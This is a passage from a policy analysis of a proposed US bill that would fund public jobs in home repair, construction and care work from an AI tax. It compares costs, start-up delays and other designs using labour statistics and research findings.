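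PRIA also mentions no ban on replacing existing staff, though such bans are common. The main federal training law forbids programmes to displace current employees, and a House bill on long-term care workers has a section headed "supplement, not supplant", the usual phrase for a rule that federal money must add to local spending. Without such a rule, recipients could use a federal grant to pay for workers whom a state, city or charity would have paid for anyway, which is known as fiscal substitution.

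Suppose the imaginary city already paid four repair workers itself and moved them onto the grant. The federal government would be paying for 12 jobs, but only eight would be new, so each additional job would cost $112,500 instead of $75,000. The city would have $300,000 to spend on something else. If it hired four librarians with the money, the programme would still have added 12 jobs, though four would be in a field the Work Protection Administration had not chosen. If it cut property taxes, most of the benefit would go to homeowners.

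A count of grant-funded workers would not show net jobs, the more useful measure. Net jobs are those that would not have existed without the programme, minus jobs lost or not created elsewhere because of it. To estimate them, the agency could start by asking each applicant how many people it had employed in the same work over the previous three years. It could also compare later total employment in cities that narrowly won a grant and cities that narrowly lost. The two groups would be similar in most other ways, so a difference would be good evidence of the programme's effect. Competitive scoring makes that comparison possible, which is one advantage of Casar's design over paying every city by formula.

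### How long it would take

The 2021 infrastructure law shows how slowly federal money can turn into work. It included $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it, most of which reached the states as follows:

1. In November 2021, President Biden signed the law.
2. In May 2022, the Commerce Department published the rules and invited states to take part.
3. In June 2023, once officials had better maps of who lacked service, the department announced each state's share.
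4. In June 2025, the Trump administration rewrote the rules and made states hold another round of bidding.
5. In November 2025, the department began approving the states' revised final plans.

Most states waited four years before they could start spending their share on construction. The same law set aside $5 billion for electric car chargers, and the first charging station it paid for opened in Ohio in December 2023, 25 months after the signing.

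A home-repair crew needs no national map, so it could start sooner. But grant programmes for jobs face some of the same political risks. Congress authorised the Tech Hubs programme, which funds regional centres of innovation, in August 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration chose six more recipients, for awards of $22 million to $48 million each. Work Shift reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all six awards that May, calling the selection "rushed, opaque, and unfair", and announced a new competition with awards due in early 2026. The department promised in a fact sheet that the new terms would drop the previous administration's policy priorities, including its preference for unions.

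This matters for Casar's bill because unions support it and could receive its grants. A president who disliked the programme could rewrite the rules of the grant competitions or delay action on applications. PRIA's summary also does not make clear whether money could leave the trust fund without an annual vote in Congress. If a vote were required, a hostile majority could leave the AI tax revenue unspent.

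If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the tax would apply from mid-2028. Suppose the first money arrived that autumn, the grant competition took six months, and the city needed another three months to hire. The crew would then start work in the summer of 2029, two years after the bill became law. The work could start later, because PRIA describes the tax as annual and companies might not pay until after the first year ends.

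The Work Protection Administration could save time by holding its first grant competition before the tax began, but it might have no money to do so, because its budget would come from the trust fund, which would still be empty. It could borrow staff from the rest of the Labor Department, but the department may be short-staffed itself. Bloomberg Law's *House Moves to Block More Labor Department Job Corps Closures* (2026) reports that a House Republican spending bill would cut the department's budget by more than $3 billion, including $25 million from the Wage and Hour Division, which enforces the minimum wage and family leave laws.

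GovAI doubts that programmes built on pilots and grants could grow fast enough if AI's effects arrived quickly. For Casar's programme, most of the delay would come at the start. Once the city had a crew, supervisors and a reporting system, it could add a second crew in a few months if higher unemployment brought in more money. That is a good reason to start small before a crisis, as Asad Ramzanali suggested when he called for a prototype now in the sponsors' statement.

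### Other ways to create public jobs

The Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that Casar cites as his inspiration, put workers directly on the federal payroll. Local governments proposed most of the projects and paid part of the cost, but the federal government approved them and paid the wages. President Roosevelt created the agency in May 1935, and it employed more than 2.5 million people by the end of the year. Unlike a new agency, it could use lists of needy people that earlier relief programmes had assembled, and Congress had given Roosevelt the money in advance. Even so, no competitive grant programme has put people to work nearly as fast.

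Direct hiring also lets the government decide who gets the work. The Works Progress Administration took most of its workers from the relief rolls, so it could be reasonably sure they needed jobs. But officials who control millions of jobs can use them to win votes. Congress passed the Hatch Act of 1939, which restricts political campaigning by federal employees, after accusations that officials had pressed relief workers to support favoured candidates in 1938.

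Ro Khanna's Work for America plan is a modern version of this design. *Rep. Khanna's 14-Point Plan for America* (Khanna, 2026) proposes a million national civil service jobs for college and trade school graduates, who would work in schools and parks, on public projects, or on research goals such as quantum computing. The plan is compatible with Casar's bill, which Khanna cosponsors, but is far larger. At current AI sales, the AI tax would pay for about one in twenty of the jobs Khanna proposes.

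Khanna puts the cost of his plan at $60 billion a year, or $60,000 for each of a million recruits. If $60,000 is the salary, his estimate leaves out health insurance, supervision and the employer's payroll tax, which alone would add about $4.6 billion. His focus on graduates fits the evidence that AI is hurting young people's chances of being hired, but it would exclude a 45-year-old call-centre worker who never went to college. The plan would also need a faster hiring process than the civil service uses now, because the federal government takes about 100 days to fill an ordinary vacancy and a million recruits would increase its civilian workforce by roughly half.

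A job guarantee would reach the most people. Elizabeth Warren has called for "a new jobs guarantee so that all Americans have good-paying work" (quoted in Common Dreams). Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, has reintroduced a House resolution for a guarantee of locally run jobs paying at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). A resolution like this sets out a goal and would not create the programme.

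In his May article, Casar wanted a programme that "makes sure we do not leave millions without work". Only a job guarantee could ensure that, because its budget would have to grow with the number of people who signed up, which is also why it would be so expensive. The median US wage was just under $24 an hour in 2024, so about half of all employees could have earned more in a job paying $25. Even if only 1 percent of the labour force signed up, the guarantee would cost more than thirty times what the AI tax would raise now. Officials would have little say over who got a job, which limits favouritism, but they could still give the more pleasant jobs to their friends. They would also have to find useful work for everyone who signed up, including in towns with few public employers.

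Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, has proposed aid to state and local governments that hire laid-off workers. This could be the quickest design, because most governments already have vacancies, pay scales and personnel offices. Congress can also get money to them fast when it uses a formula. It passed $350 billion in pandemic aid for state, local and tribal governments in March 2021, and the Treasury began paying it out in May. But quick payments do not guarantee quick hiring, and governments had until the end of 2026 to finish spending that aid.

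Aid of this kind would also be better targeted than Casar's grants, because a government would have to hire a laid-off worker to receive it. But fiscal substitution would be a serious problem unless the aid covered only additional posts, because a government could use the money for posts it would have filled anyway. The aid would also do little for graduates who had never had a job.

The table gives my rough judgement of each design. "Control" means how far the federal government could decide what work people did and check that it got done.

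| Design | Speed | Control | Reach | Risk of favouritism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casar's competitive grants | Slow to start | Medium | Only places that win grants | High, because officials pick the winners |
| Direct federal hiring | Fast with special hiring rules, otherwise slow | High | As many people as Congress pays for | High, because officials control the jobs |
| Job guarantee | Slow to set up, then automatic | Low if localities run it | Everyone who wants a job | Low for getting a job, higher for getting a good one |
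| Aid for hiring laid-off workers | Fast | Low | Laid-off workers near a government that is hiring | Low between governments, higher within them |

Casar's design gives the federal government more control than the table may suggest, because agencies can generally reclaim grant money that recipients misspend. Casar could also borrow terms from Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), which would require employers that receive grants to agree to the recovery of misused funds, consult their workers, and report on how they retained or redeployed those workers.

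Competitive grants seem workable for 42,000 jobs, because at that scale the Work Protection Administration could read the applications carefully and learn which projects succeed. They would be a poor way to employ a million people quickly, since at 12 workers per grant that would take more than 83,000 winning applications. If U-4 rose sharply, it would make more sense to send additional money by formula to recipients whose earlier projects had succeeded, on condition that they kept their existing staff and hired people who had been out of work for months.

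## Jobs in housing and infrastructure

Construction jobs cost much more than the $75,000 a year assumed so far. Published estimates suggest that $1 million spent on buildings directly employs about four people for a year, or one for every $250,000, because most of the money goes to costs other than pay. If grants covered the full cost of such projects, the AI tax would support about 12,500 jobs at current AI sales, compared with 42,000 at $75,000 each.

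### Where the money goes

A housing authority might use a grant to build affordable apartments, a charity to insulate old houses, a county to resurface roads, and a town to replace water mains.

Pay is a small part of the budget for work like this. IMPLAN, a company whose economic model is used for many job estimates, analysed the 2021 infrastructure bill and estimated that about 26 cents of each dollar of direct spending would go to the people doing the work. About 51 cents would buy materials and services from other firms, and the rest would cover profits, taxes on production and the cost of owning equipment.

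$75,000 would not pay for an average construction worker for a year, even with no materials to buy. Employers in the industry spent $51.23 an hour on pay and benefits in early 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction*, or about $102,000 for 2,000 hours. Labourers, whose median wage was $47,430 in 2025, would cost about $68,000 with benefits in the industry's usual proportion, leaving $7,000 of the $75,000 for tools, supervision and materials.

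At $250,000 per job, the imaginary city's 12-person repair crew would cost $3 million a year instead of $900,000. The Work Protection Administration could fund more jobs with the same money by paying only for the workers and leaving cities to buy the materials, but poor cities would struggle to pay for them.

New homes may also need land. If a housing authority spent $200,000 of a $1 million grant on a plot, that money would go to the landowner and employ almost nobody. The other $800,000 would support 3.2 direct jobs. A city that built on a car park it already owned could spend the whole grant on construction, which would support four direct jobs.

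### Direct, indirect and induced jobs

The Federal Highway Administration's *Employment Impacts of Highway Infrastructure Investment* defines three kinds of job that an estimate may count:

- A direct job is one that the project itself pays for, such as a roofer's.
- An indirect job is at a supplier, such as the factory that makes the tiles.
- An induced job appears elsewhere because workers and firms have more income to spend, for instance at the café where the roofer eats lunch.

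*Employment Impacts of New U.S. Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Infrastructure Laws* (Pollin, Wicks-Lim and colleagues, 2023) estimated all three for the 2021 infrastructure law. The table shows how many jobs $1 million supports for a year. The last column is $1 million divided by the number of direct jobs.

| Type of work | Direct jobs | Direct jobs in construction | Indirect jobs | Induced jobs | All jobs | Spending per direct job |
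| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land restoration and resilience | 6.6 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 14.1 | $152,000 |
| Buildings | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 11.6 | $250,000 |
| Roads, bridges and ports | 3.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 10.5 | $256,000 |
| Water systems | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 9.3 | $345,000 |
| Broadband | 2.4 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 8.4 | $417,000 |

Water projects employ fewer people directly because they need a lot of pipes, pumps and treatment equipment. Most of their direct jobs are in services or manufacturing, and few are in construction. The estimates use economic data from 2021, so each job would cost more now.

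The gap between repair work and equipment-heavy projects can be even wider. Pollin and Chakraborty (2020), in *Job Creation Estimates Through Proposed Economic Stimulus Measures*, estimated that $1 million supports 9.9 direct jobs when spent on repairing gas pipeline leaks and 3.2 when spent on electricity projects. Leak repair mainly requires people to dig and patch, while electricity projects have to buy transformers and cable. The two support almost the same number of indirect jobs (2.9 and 3.1) and induced jobs (4.5 and 4.2), so nearly all of the difference is in the number of people the project itself employs.

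The ranking is probably sound, but some of the 2020 figures look too high. For example, the figure for surface transport is 11.6 direct jobs per $1 million, about three times the 2023 estimate for roads, and inflation cannot explain a gap that size. At that rate, each job would cost $86,000, including asphalt and machinery, which is less than the average construction worker now costs in pay and benefits alone.

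Industry figures are closer to the lower estimates. The trade association Associated Builders and Contractors assumes about 3.5 construction jobs per $1 million of extra spending in its *ABC 2026 Construction Industry Workforce Shortage Model*, and the construction analyst Zarenski uses about five. The federal government removed its own tables of jobs supported by spending in February 2026 because some of the underlying data were wrong, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment and Total Requirements Matrix*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Direct and total jobs supported by $1 million in final demand*, an older analysis based on those tables, found about six direct jobs per $1 million of infrastructure spending, compared with 9.8 across the whole economy.

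Officials can report very different job totals for the same project, depending on which jobs they count. In 2011 White House economists estimated that $1 billion of highway and transit spending would support 13,000 jobs for a year, including direct jobs, jobs at suppliers, and jobs supported by those workers' spending. If the Work Protection Administration spent $3.1 billion on buildings, it could report about 12,500 direct jobs or 36,000 jobs in total. Only the direct jobs would appear on the payrolls of grant recipients and their contractors.

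The larger number would also be misleading because, according to IMPLAN, its results don't include opportunity costs. Here, those costs include the jobs that AI companies and their customers would have supported if they had kept the money they paid in tax.

### How many homes are missing

Builders would not run out of useful work, though estimates of the housing shortage vary widely. NAHB's *The Size of the Housing Shortage* (2026) gives the lowest of the main estimates, 1.2 million homes. NAHB, the home builders' trade association, calculated how many more homes would return vacancy rates to normal. The Congressional Research Service lists estimates of 3.7 million from Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored mortgage company, and 4.7 million from Zillow, a property website. Realtor.com, another property website, puts the shortage at 4.03 million for 2025, according to Business Journal Daily.

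White House economists estimate that the US is short 10 million homes. They calculated how many more single-family homes builders would have added if they had kept up their historical pace from before 2008, as Gantert explains in *US Faces Shortage of 10 Million Homes, White House Says* (2026). This is the least convincing of the estimates, because the earlier period included a housing bubble and faster population growth.

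Housing construction nearly kept up with new demand in 2025, when Realtor.com counted 1.41 million new households and 1.36 million housing starts. Most of the shortage is therefore a backlog from earlier years. Realtor.com's economists think ending the shortage would take years even if construction rose 50 percent above its 2025 pace, according to Real Estate News (2026).

Under any of these estimates, the AI tax would barely reduce the housing shortage. If an affordable home cost $300,000 to build, $3.1 billion would pay for about 10,000 homes a year, less than 1 percent of even NAHB's figure.

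### Whether there are builders to hire

Most experienced builders already have work. Construction unemployment was 3.6 percent in October 2026, compared with 4.1 percent across all industries, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show 8.33 million construction employees in June, average pay of $41.36 an hour, and 330,000 vacancies in May. The Associated General Contractors, an industry group, reports in *Contractors Add 11,000 Jobs in September, Construction Unemployment Rate Drops to 3.5%* (2026) that hourly wages rose 4.3 percent over the year to September and that the number of jobseekers with construction experience fell sharply.

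In a market like this, a city that hired an electrician would probably take her from another employer. If that employer could not replace her, the grant would not add a job overall.

The other employer might well be building a data centre. Spending on data centres jumped in October while other projects were "being held back", in the words of an industry economist quoted in Obando's *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (2026). Casar's programme would then tax AI companies and use the money to compete with them for electricians. Casar might accept that, since he sees slower adoption of AI as partly a good thing, but competing for electricians would not help anyone who was out of work.

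Some builders need work. Construction lost 3,000 jobs overall in October, but nonresidential construction gained 13,300, which implies that home building lost about 16,000. These figures could change, because the Labor Department has already lowered its September and October job totals for the whole economy by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

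Only half of metropolitan areas added construction jobs over the past year, according to the Associated General Contractors' *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). The Houston area gained the most jobs and the Atlanta area lost the most. A housing grant would therefore be more likely to employ idle carpenters in Atlanta than in Houston, where it would be more likely to pull carpenters off other sites. The Work Protection Administration could give construction grants first to places where builders were out of work.

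At current AI sales, the programme would support 12,500 jobs, about 0.15 percent of construction employment, which is too few to raise wages nationally. A much larger programme could raise them unless construction was in a slump. In early 2010, after the housing crash, more than a quarter of construction workers were unemployed, and grants could have put many of them to work without hiring anyone away from private projects.

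But unemployment caused by AI might differ from unemployment in 2010. If AI companies kept building data centres while office workers lost their jobs, U-4 could rise and raise the AI tax while electricians were still hard to find. Construction grants would then increase employment less than grants for other kinds of work.

### Permits, zoning and land

A housing authority can have enough money for 30 flats and still be unable to build them. If the city has zoned the site for detached houses, the authority needs a zoning change, which neighbours may oppose. It may then have to wait for an environmental review and building permits. Gantert reports that the White House blames the housing shortage partly on fees, mandates and permitting delays.

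The federal government is trying to speed up homebuilding. President Trump signed two executive orders in March 2026 directing federal agencies to reduce housing regulation, according to Fortune (2026). The House has also considered the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, a bill to increase the supply of homes (Congressional Record, *Housing for the 21st Century Act*). But local governments control most zoning, so federal changes can remove only some of the obstacles.

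These delays would hold up jobs as well as homes. If a city hired 12 workers at $75,000 a year each and then waited six months for a permit, it would spend $450,000 on people who could not start building. A sensible city would wait for the permit before hiring, but the grant would do nothing for the unemployed in the meantime.

Repairs mostly avoid zoning and permit delays, because a new roof does not change how the land is used and usually needs at most a simple permit. For new homes, the Work Protection Administration could favour projects that already have their land, zoning and permits. That would reward cities for speeding up their own approvals, but it would disadvantage charities, which cannot change the rules.

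### Starting work and staying in it

A newcomer could start some construction jobs within weeks, while others take years to learn. The table gives typical routes into four occupations, with median pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Job | Typical way in | Median hourly pay, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labourer | Short training on the job | $22.80 |
| Equipment operator | Longer training on the job, or an apprenticeship of about three years | $29.71 |
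| Carpenter | Several years of learning on the job, or an apprenticeship of three to four years | $29.31 |
| Electrician | An apprenticeship of four to five years, and a licence in most states | $29.71 |

Insulating lofts and clearing sites are also quick to learn. Apprentices earn wages and do useful work from the start, but a qualified worker has to supervise them, so a shortage of electricians limits how many new ones a city can train. The home-repair crew could perhaps train eight beginners if it had four experienced people to lead them.

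Most of these jobs do not require a degree. Pollin and colleagues found that 46 percent of workers in the kinds of jobs the infrastructure law directly creates had no education beyond high school, compared with 34 percent of all US workers. About 80 percent were men, so a programme that spent heavily on construction would need to recruit women deliberately to help both sexes equally. Only 38 percent of the jobs in the buildings category came with employer health insurance, so the bill's requirement for good health cover would make its construction jobs better than most, and more expensive.

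The bill's preference for permanent jobs fits poorly with new construction. If 12 people spend two years building a block of flats, the project provides 24 job-years, and then all 12 need new jobs.

Experienced builders can often move to another site. Zarenski estimates that the number of people building factories fell from about 1.25 million in January 2025 to about 750,000 as a factory-building boom ended. But construction unemployment is low, so many of those workers probably found other building work. A labourer with six months' experience would find that harder, especially in a slump.

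Repair and maintenance suit permanent jobs better, because water mains keep leaking and public housing needs work every year. A city that found money to continue after the grant could keep the same crew and train its beginners fully. Apprentice electricians most need the job to continue, since a one-year grant would cover only the first year of a four- or five-year apprenticeship. Before hiring one, the city should arrange for a contractor or a union training scheme to take over the training when the grant ends.

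## Jobs in child care and elder care

Care grants would create several times as many jobs as construction grants, because most of the money would go to wages. At current AI sales, the AI tax could fund about 54,000 child care workers or home care aides at today's typical wage, or 42,000 at $50,000 a year. The same money would directly employ about 12,500 people on building projects. But care employers already struggle to fill jobs at today's wage, so they may not be able to fill all 54,000 unless other work becomes scarce.

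### How care differs from construction

Home care aides work in clients' homes, so there are few costs besides their pay, such as gloves and bus fare. A child care centre also has to pay for rent, food and insurance, but staff usually account for well over half of its budget. On infrastructure projects, about a quarter of spending goes to the people doing the work.

The need for care is also permanent, since a nursery gets a new group of toddlers every autumn. Care jobs therefore fit the bill's priority for permanent jobs better than jobs in new construction do.

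Care work is also hard to automate, which is part of its appeal to the bill's sponsors. When Casar listed useful work that needs humans, he began with looking after an ageing population.

### Employment, pay and turnover

Home care aides help older and disabled people wash, dress, eat and get around. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that there were about 4.3 million of them in 2024 (*Home Health and Personal Care Aides*) and 991,600 child care workers (*Childcare Workers*). The child care figure leaves out preschool teachers, who usually need a two-year degree and earn slightly more.

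The table adds newer child care pay figures from O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, a federal database. The newer projections for aides come from Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) and a care company's press release in Washington City Paper. Both report Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

| | Child care workers | Home care aides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs, 2024 | 991,600 | 4,347,700 |
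| Median hourly pay | $16.82 (2025) | $16.78 (2024) |
| Median pay for a full-time year | $34,980 (2025) | $34,900 (2024) |
| Projected change in jobs over ten years | 3 percent fall (29,200 jobs) | 18 percent rise (847,300 jobs) |
| Projected openings each year | 160,200 | 760,500 |

Most job openings in child care and home care come from workers leaving. All the projected child care openings, about one a year for every six jobs, would replace people who change occupation or stop working. In home care, job growth accounts for only about 85,000 of the 760,500 openings a year.

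These projections don't count an aide who moves from one agency to another, so employers see more turnover than the table shows. Gene Sperling, in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, puts yearly turnover at about 40 percent among direct support professionals, who assist people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. He says they leave for better-paid work, even routine service jobs.

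Many care workers also earn less than the full-time figures. Direct care workers, who include home care aides and nursing assistants, had median earnings of just under $26,000 a year, according to PHI (2025), a research group that studies the care workforce. Part-time work explains much of the difference. More than a third of these workers live in low-income households.

### Empty posts and missing money

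A child care centre may have an empty classroom because nobody will work there for $16.82 an hour, or because local parents can't afford the fees. A grant for five more posts at the same wage could fill the room with staff and children if the problem is fees, but will mostly produce five more vacancies if the problem is pay.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects child care employment to shrink, partly because birth rates are falling and partly because the rising cost of care limits demand. Its projection reflects what families can pay for, so a subsidy could change it. In home care, states have waiting lists with more than 600,000 names for services under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Not everyone on the lists would qualify, but many are waiting because their state has not funded a place.

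There is also evidence that workers are scarce. HRSA, the federal agency that projects demand for health workers, expects demand to grow by 38 percent for personal care aides and 36 percent for home health aides. It compares this with an earlier Bureau of Labor Statistics projection of 17 percent growth in employment over ten years, and suggests that supply may be growing more slowly than demand. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because HRSA's projections usually cover 15 years. At a steady pace, demand would grow by about 23 percent in ten years.

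There is strong evidence that higher pay keeps care workers in their jobs. In a randomised trial in Virginia, led by Daphna Bassok of the University of Virginia, the state offered early-years teachers $1,500 over eight months if they stayed. In child care centres, the bonus cut the share who left from 30 percent to 15 percent, and it cost little compared with replacing a teacher.

Attracting new people costs much more. In 2022, Washington, D.C., began supplementing child care workers' pay, by at least $10,000 a year for full-time staff. The research firm Mathematica estimated that the supplements had raised employment by about 7 percent by the end of 2023. If 100 workers become 107 and each gets $10,000, the city spends $1.07 million a year to gain seven workers, or roughly $150,000 for each, on top of their ordinary wages. Most of that money goes to raises for the original 100 workers, which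 add no jobs.

As with electricians, a grant-funded centre that paid $24 an hour might simply hire staff away from nearby centres. The Work Protection Administration could reduce this problem by raising pay at all the centres in a town, but the money would then pay for fewer new jobs.

If AI caused many layoffs, as Casar fears, the shortage of workers would ease because more people would accept $16.82 an hour. Grants for extra care jobs would therefore work best in that situation. With unemployment at 4 percent, a programme would probably need to spend more of its money on raising pay.

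Grants could also pay for jobs that would exist anyway. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the 847,300 extra aides even without Casar's bill, so a grant would add a job only if Medicaid or a family would not have paid for that aide. States will be tempted to use the grants to replace Medicaid money, since the tax and spending law of 2025 cut projected federal Medicaid spending by about $900 billion over ten years. That averages about $90 billion a year, more than 20 times what the AI tax would raise now.

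### What one child care job would cost

Suppose a centre employs a child care worker full time at the median wage and offers no health insurance or paid family leave. The table compares the centre's costs now with its costs under the bill's conditions. The figures include the same illustrative $12,000 for health insurance used for the home-repair crew, and are based on one worker in ten taking the full 12 weeks of leave each year.

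| Yearly cost | Median pay, no benefits | Median pay, bill's benefits | $50,000 pay, bill's benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wage | $34,980 | $34,980 | $50,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $2,676 | $2,676 | $3,825 |
| Health insurance | none | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Cover for leave | none | $869 | $1,242 |
| Total | $37,656 | $50,525 | $67,067 |

The benefits would increase the cost of the job by about a third without raising the worker's wage. Health insurance accounts for nearly all of the increase. Leave adds little per worker because the centre can spread the cost over ten workers, but a centre with only two staff would have to pay about $8,700 for a replacement in a year when one of them took the full 12 weeks.

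If the worker looks after four infants, a common legal maximum, the benefits would add about $3,200 a year to the cost of each child's place. Parents who already struggle with the fees could not easily pay that, which helps explain why so many centres offer poor benefits.

Part-time jobs would be even harder to afford. At 30 hours a week, the bill's minimum, the median wage comes to about $26,200 a year, so the health insurance would add 46 percent to that pay.

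Supervision and supplies add about $8,000 per job, bringing the total cost to $58,500 for a job at median pay and $75,000 for a job paying $50,000. The estimates of 54,000 and 42,000 jobs are based on these costs, which don't include building or renting new classrooms. Even 54,000 jobs would equal only about 1 percent of the child care workers and aides already employed.

### The child care stabilisation grants of 2021 to 2023

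Congress last paid for child care staff on a large scale during the pandemic. The American Rescue Plan of March 2021 included about $24 billion in stabilisation grants. The AI tax, at roughly $3.9 billion a year, would take about six years to raise that much.

The federal government divided the money among the states by formula, and the states had to pass on at least 90 percent of it. Centres and home-based carers could apply to the state agencies that already ran child care subsidies. The size of a grant depended on the provider's running costs. Providers could spend it on wages, rent or supplies, but they had to promise not to cut their staff's pay. More than 220,000 providers received about $100,000 each on average, and centres got much more than home-based carers.

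Child care employment fell by more than a third in the spring of 2020 and was close to its earlier level when the grants ended in September 2023. The number of jobs the grants saved is hard to estimate because the rest of the economy was reopening at the same time. The evidence on pay is somewhat clearer. Biden's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the grants raised child care workers' wages by about 10 percent after inflation. The council was assessing its own administration's policy, so its estimate deserves some caution, but the Virginia and Washington results also suggest that money for pay reaches workers and affects whether they stay.

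The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, warned in 2023 that more than 70,000 child care programmes could close when the money ran out, but closures on that scale did not happen. The numbers of licensed centres and home-based providers both rose slightly between 2023 and 2024, according to Child Care Aware of America, a child care advocacy group. Some states replaced part of the lost money with their own, and parents also paid more. Child care prices rose 29 percent between 2020 and 2024, compared with 22 percent for prices in general.

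The forecast of mass closures was probably wrong because it overestimated how much providers depended on the grants. Some would have stayed open without any help, and their grants raised pay or covered rent without saving jobs.

Casar's programme could send money through the states, as the child care stabilisation grants did. States already knew who the providers were, so they could pay them within months, much faster than a new agency could run a grant competition. But the stabilisation grants went to almost any provider who applied, including for-profit centres. Those centres apparently could not apply for Casar's grants, though a city might be able to contract with one. About two fifths of child care workers are self-employed or work in private households, and they would be even harder to reach.

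### Sperling's "double dignity jobs"

Sperling, who joined the sponsors' press call for the bill, argues that the country needs millions more of what he calls "double dignity jobs". These jobs would give workers decent pay, benefits and a career while helping other people live with dignity. His examples include child care workers, early-years teachers, college advisers, carers for older people, and people who help former prisoners find work. He would rather spend AI revenue on such jobs than on a basic income.

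His case rests largely on unmet need:

- Between 8 and 16 million Americans have disabilities such as autism, Down syndrome or cerebral palsy, but there are only about 1.5 million skilled direct support professionals.
- Eight million pupils attend schools without a single counsellor.
- There is one school psychologist for every 1,127 pupils, though some states have far fewer.

The needs are far larger than the AI tax could meet. The National Association of School Psychologists recommends one psychologist for every 500 pupils. Reaching that ratio would take about 55,000 more psychologists, more than the 42,000 jobs of any kind that the tax would fund now. Sperling imagines funding or partly subsidising 20 million jobs at $75,000 each. That would cost up to $1.5 trillion a year and support nearly 480 times as many jobs as the AI tax would fund now.

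Some of the needed jobs also require training that an unemployed person could not finish by next month. A school psychologist needs a graduate degree and supervised practice, while an aide typically needs a high school diploma and short training. Sperling accepts that not every displaced worker can move into care work or wants to. He cites research by the economist David Autor and colleagues on towns that lost factories to Chinese competition. Employment there eventually recovered through health, education and other services, but the new jobs went more to people entering the workforce than to the former factory workers.

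Sperling argues that some of these jobs would pay for themselves, saying that good preschool returns $7 to $10 for every dollar spent. Estimates that high come from small, intensive projects, most famously one in Michigan in the 1960s that taught 58 children. Large programmes have a more mixed record. In a randomised study of Tennessee's state preschool programme, children who attended were doing worse at school by sixth grade than those who did not get a place. Counting on a $7 to $10 return when budgeting for thousands of quickly hired staff would be unwise.

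His proposal does more than Casar's bill appears to do to stop states and cities from using the grants to replace their own spending. He would give them freedom over how to use the money but require them to keep up their own spending, so that the grants added jobs.

### Whether unemployed people would provide good care

A family might reasonably worry about leaving a parent with dementia with an aide who took the job only because their insurance office closed. Aides lift people, work evenings and weekends, and sometimes face violence from confused clients. Someone who hates the work may do it badly or leave as soon as they find another job.

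Evidence from past recessions is more encouraging. Markus Nagler, Marc Piopiunik and Martin West found that Florida teachers who entered the profession during recessions raised pupils' maths scores more than those who entered in better times. Ann Huff Stevens and colleagues found that when US unemployment is high, nursing homes employ more staff and fewer older people die, particularly in nursing homes. When other jobs are scarce, care employers have more applicants and can choose better ones.

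Those employers could turn people away, though. If the Work Protection Administration pressed its grant recipients to fill posts fast, it could undo the advantage. Casar's design leaves hiring decisions to the recipients, and nobody would have to take a care job to keep a benefit. Both features should help, as should the background checks and training that many states already require.

Rapid expansion can still harm quality. Quebec introduced child care at $5 a day in 1997 and quickly added places. Michael Baker, Jonathan Gruber and Kevin Milligan found that young children there became more aggressive and anxious than children elsewhere in Canada, and later linked the programme to worse health and more crime among teenagers. Other researchers have found benefits for children from poorer families. But when inspectors visited a sample of Quebec's child care settings, most met only a minimal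 standard.

Turnover makes the problem worse, because a toddler or a person with dementia has to get used to each new carer. A programme that hired people in a slump and lost its funding in the recovery would cause this disruption. The Work Protection Administration could track how long workers stayed as well as how many it hired, and expand only where inspection results were good.

### Whether AI and robots could do the work

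AI can already write care notes, plan shifts and help detect falls. It can also talk with lonely people, though some families would not want it to. These uses could reduce the number of aides needed or let the same number provide more care. For example, a home care aide who spent an hour less on records could visit another client.

Replacing the physical part of the job would take capable robots. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), a report from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that AI and automation could replace 40 percent of home health aide jobs and 25 percent of personal care aide jobs within ten years, compared with 76 percent of bookkeeper jobs. The ranking is plausible, but the numbers deserve little weight. Sanders's staff got them by asking ChatGPT, and the two kinds of aides do such similar work that the gap between their estimates is hard to explain.

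Official figures also contain little about robots. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* rank occupations partly by how well AI's abilities match their tasks. But the measures of what AI could do in theory are based on its abilities in mid-2023 or earlier, and most of the underlying sources cover only language models. The bureau warns that a low ranking does not make an occupation safe. Its job projections assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, and the bureau acknowledges in *Employment Projections* (2026) that much faster progress would probably make its methods unreliable. The expected growth in home care is therefore a good guide to the effects of an ageing population, but not to those of better robots.

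Japan has the most experience with robots in care. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots, such as lifting aids and bed monitors, employed more care workers afterwards, mostly on flexible contracts. The robots made the job easier and helped the homes keep their staff. A machine that could bathe and dress someone without a worker's help might instead reduce the number of care workers employed.

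Many states limit by law how many children one adult may look after, so a centre could not replace a worker with a robot even if the robot were good at the job. In *A people-first vision for the future of work in the age of AI*, Friedler, Booth and colleagues (2026) argue that jobs built on human relationships should stay with people, and they want minimum staffing rules for other care work, along with higher pay. Staffing rules would protect jobs only if someone paid for the staff. Without new money, a care home that had to hire more people would have to raise its fees or take fewer residents.

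### Parents who could return to work

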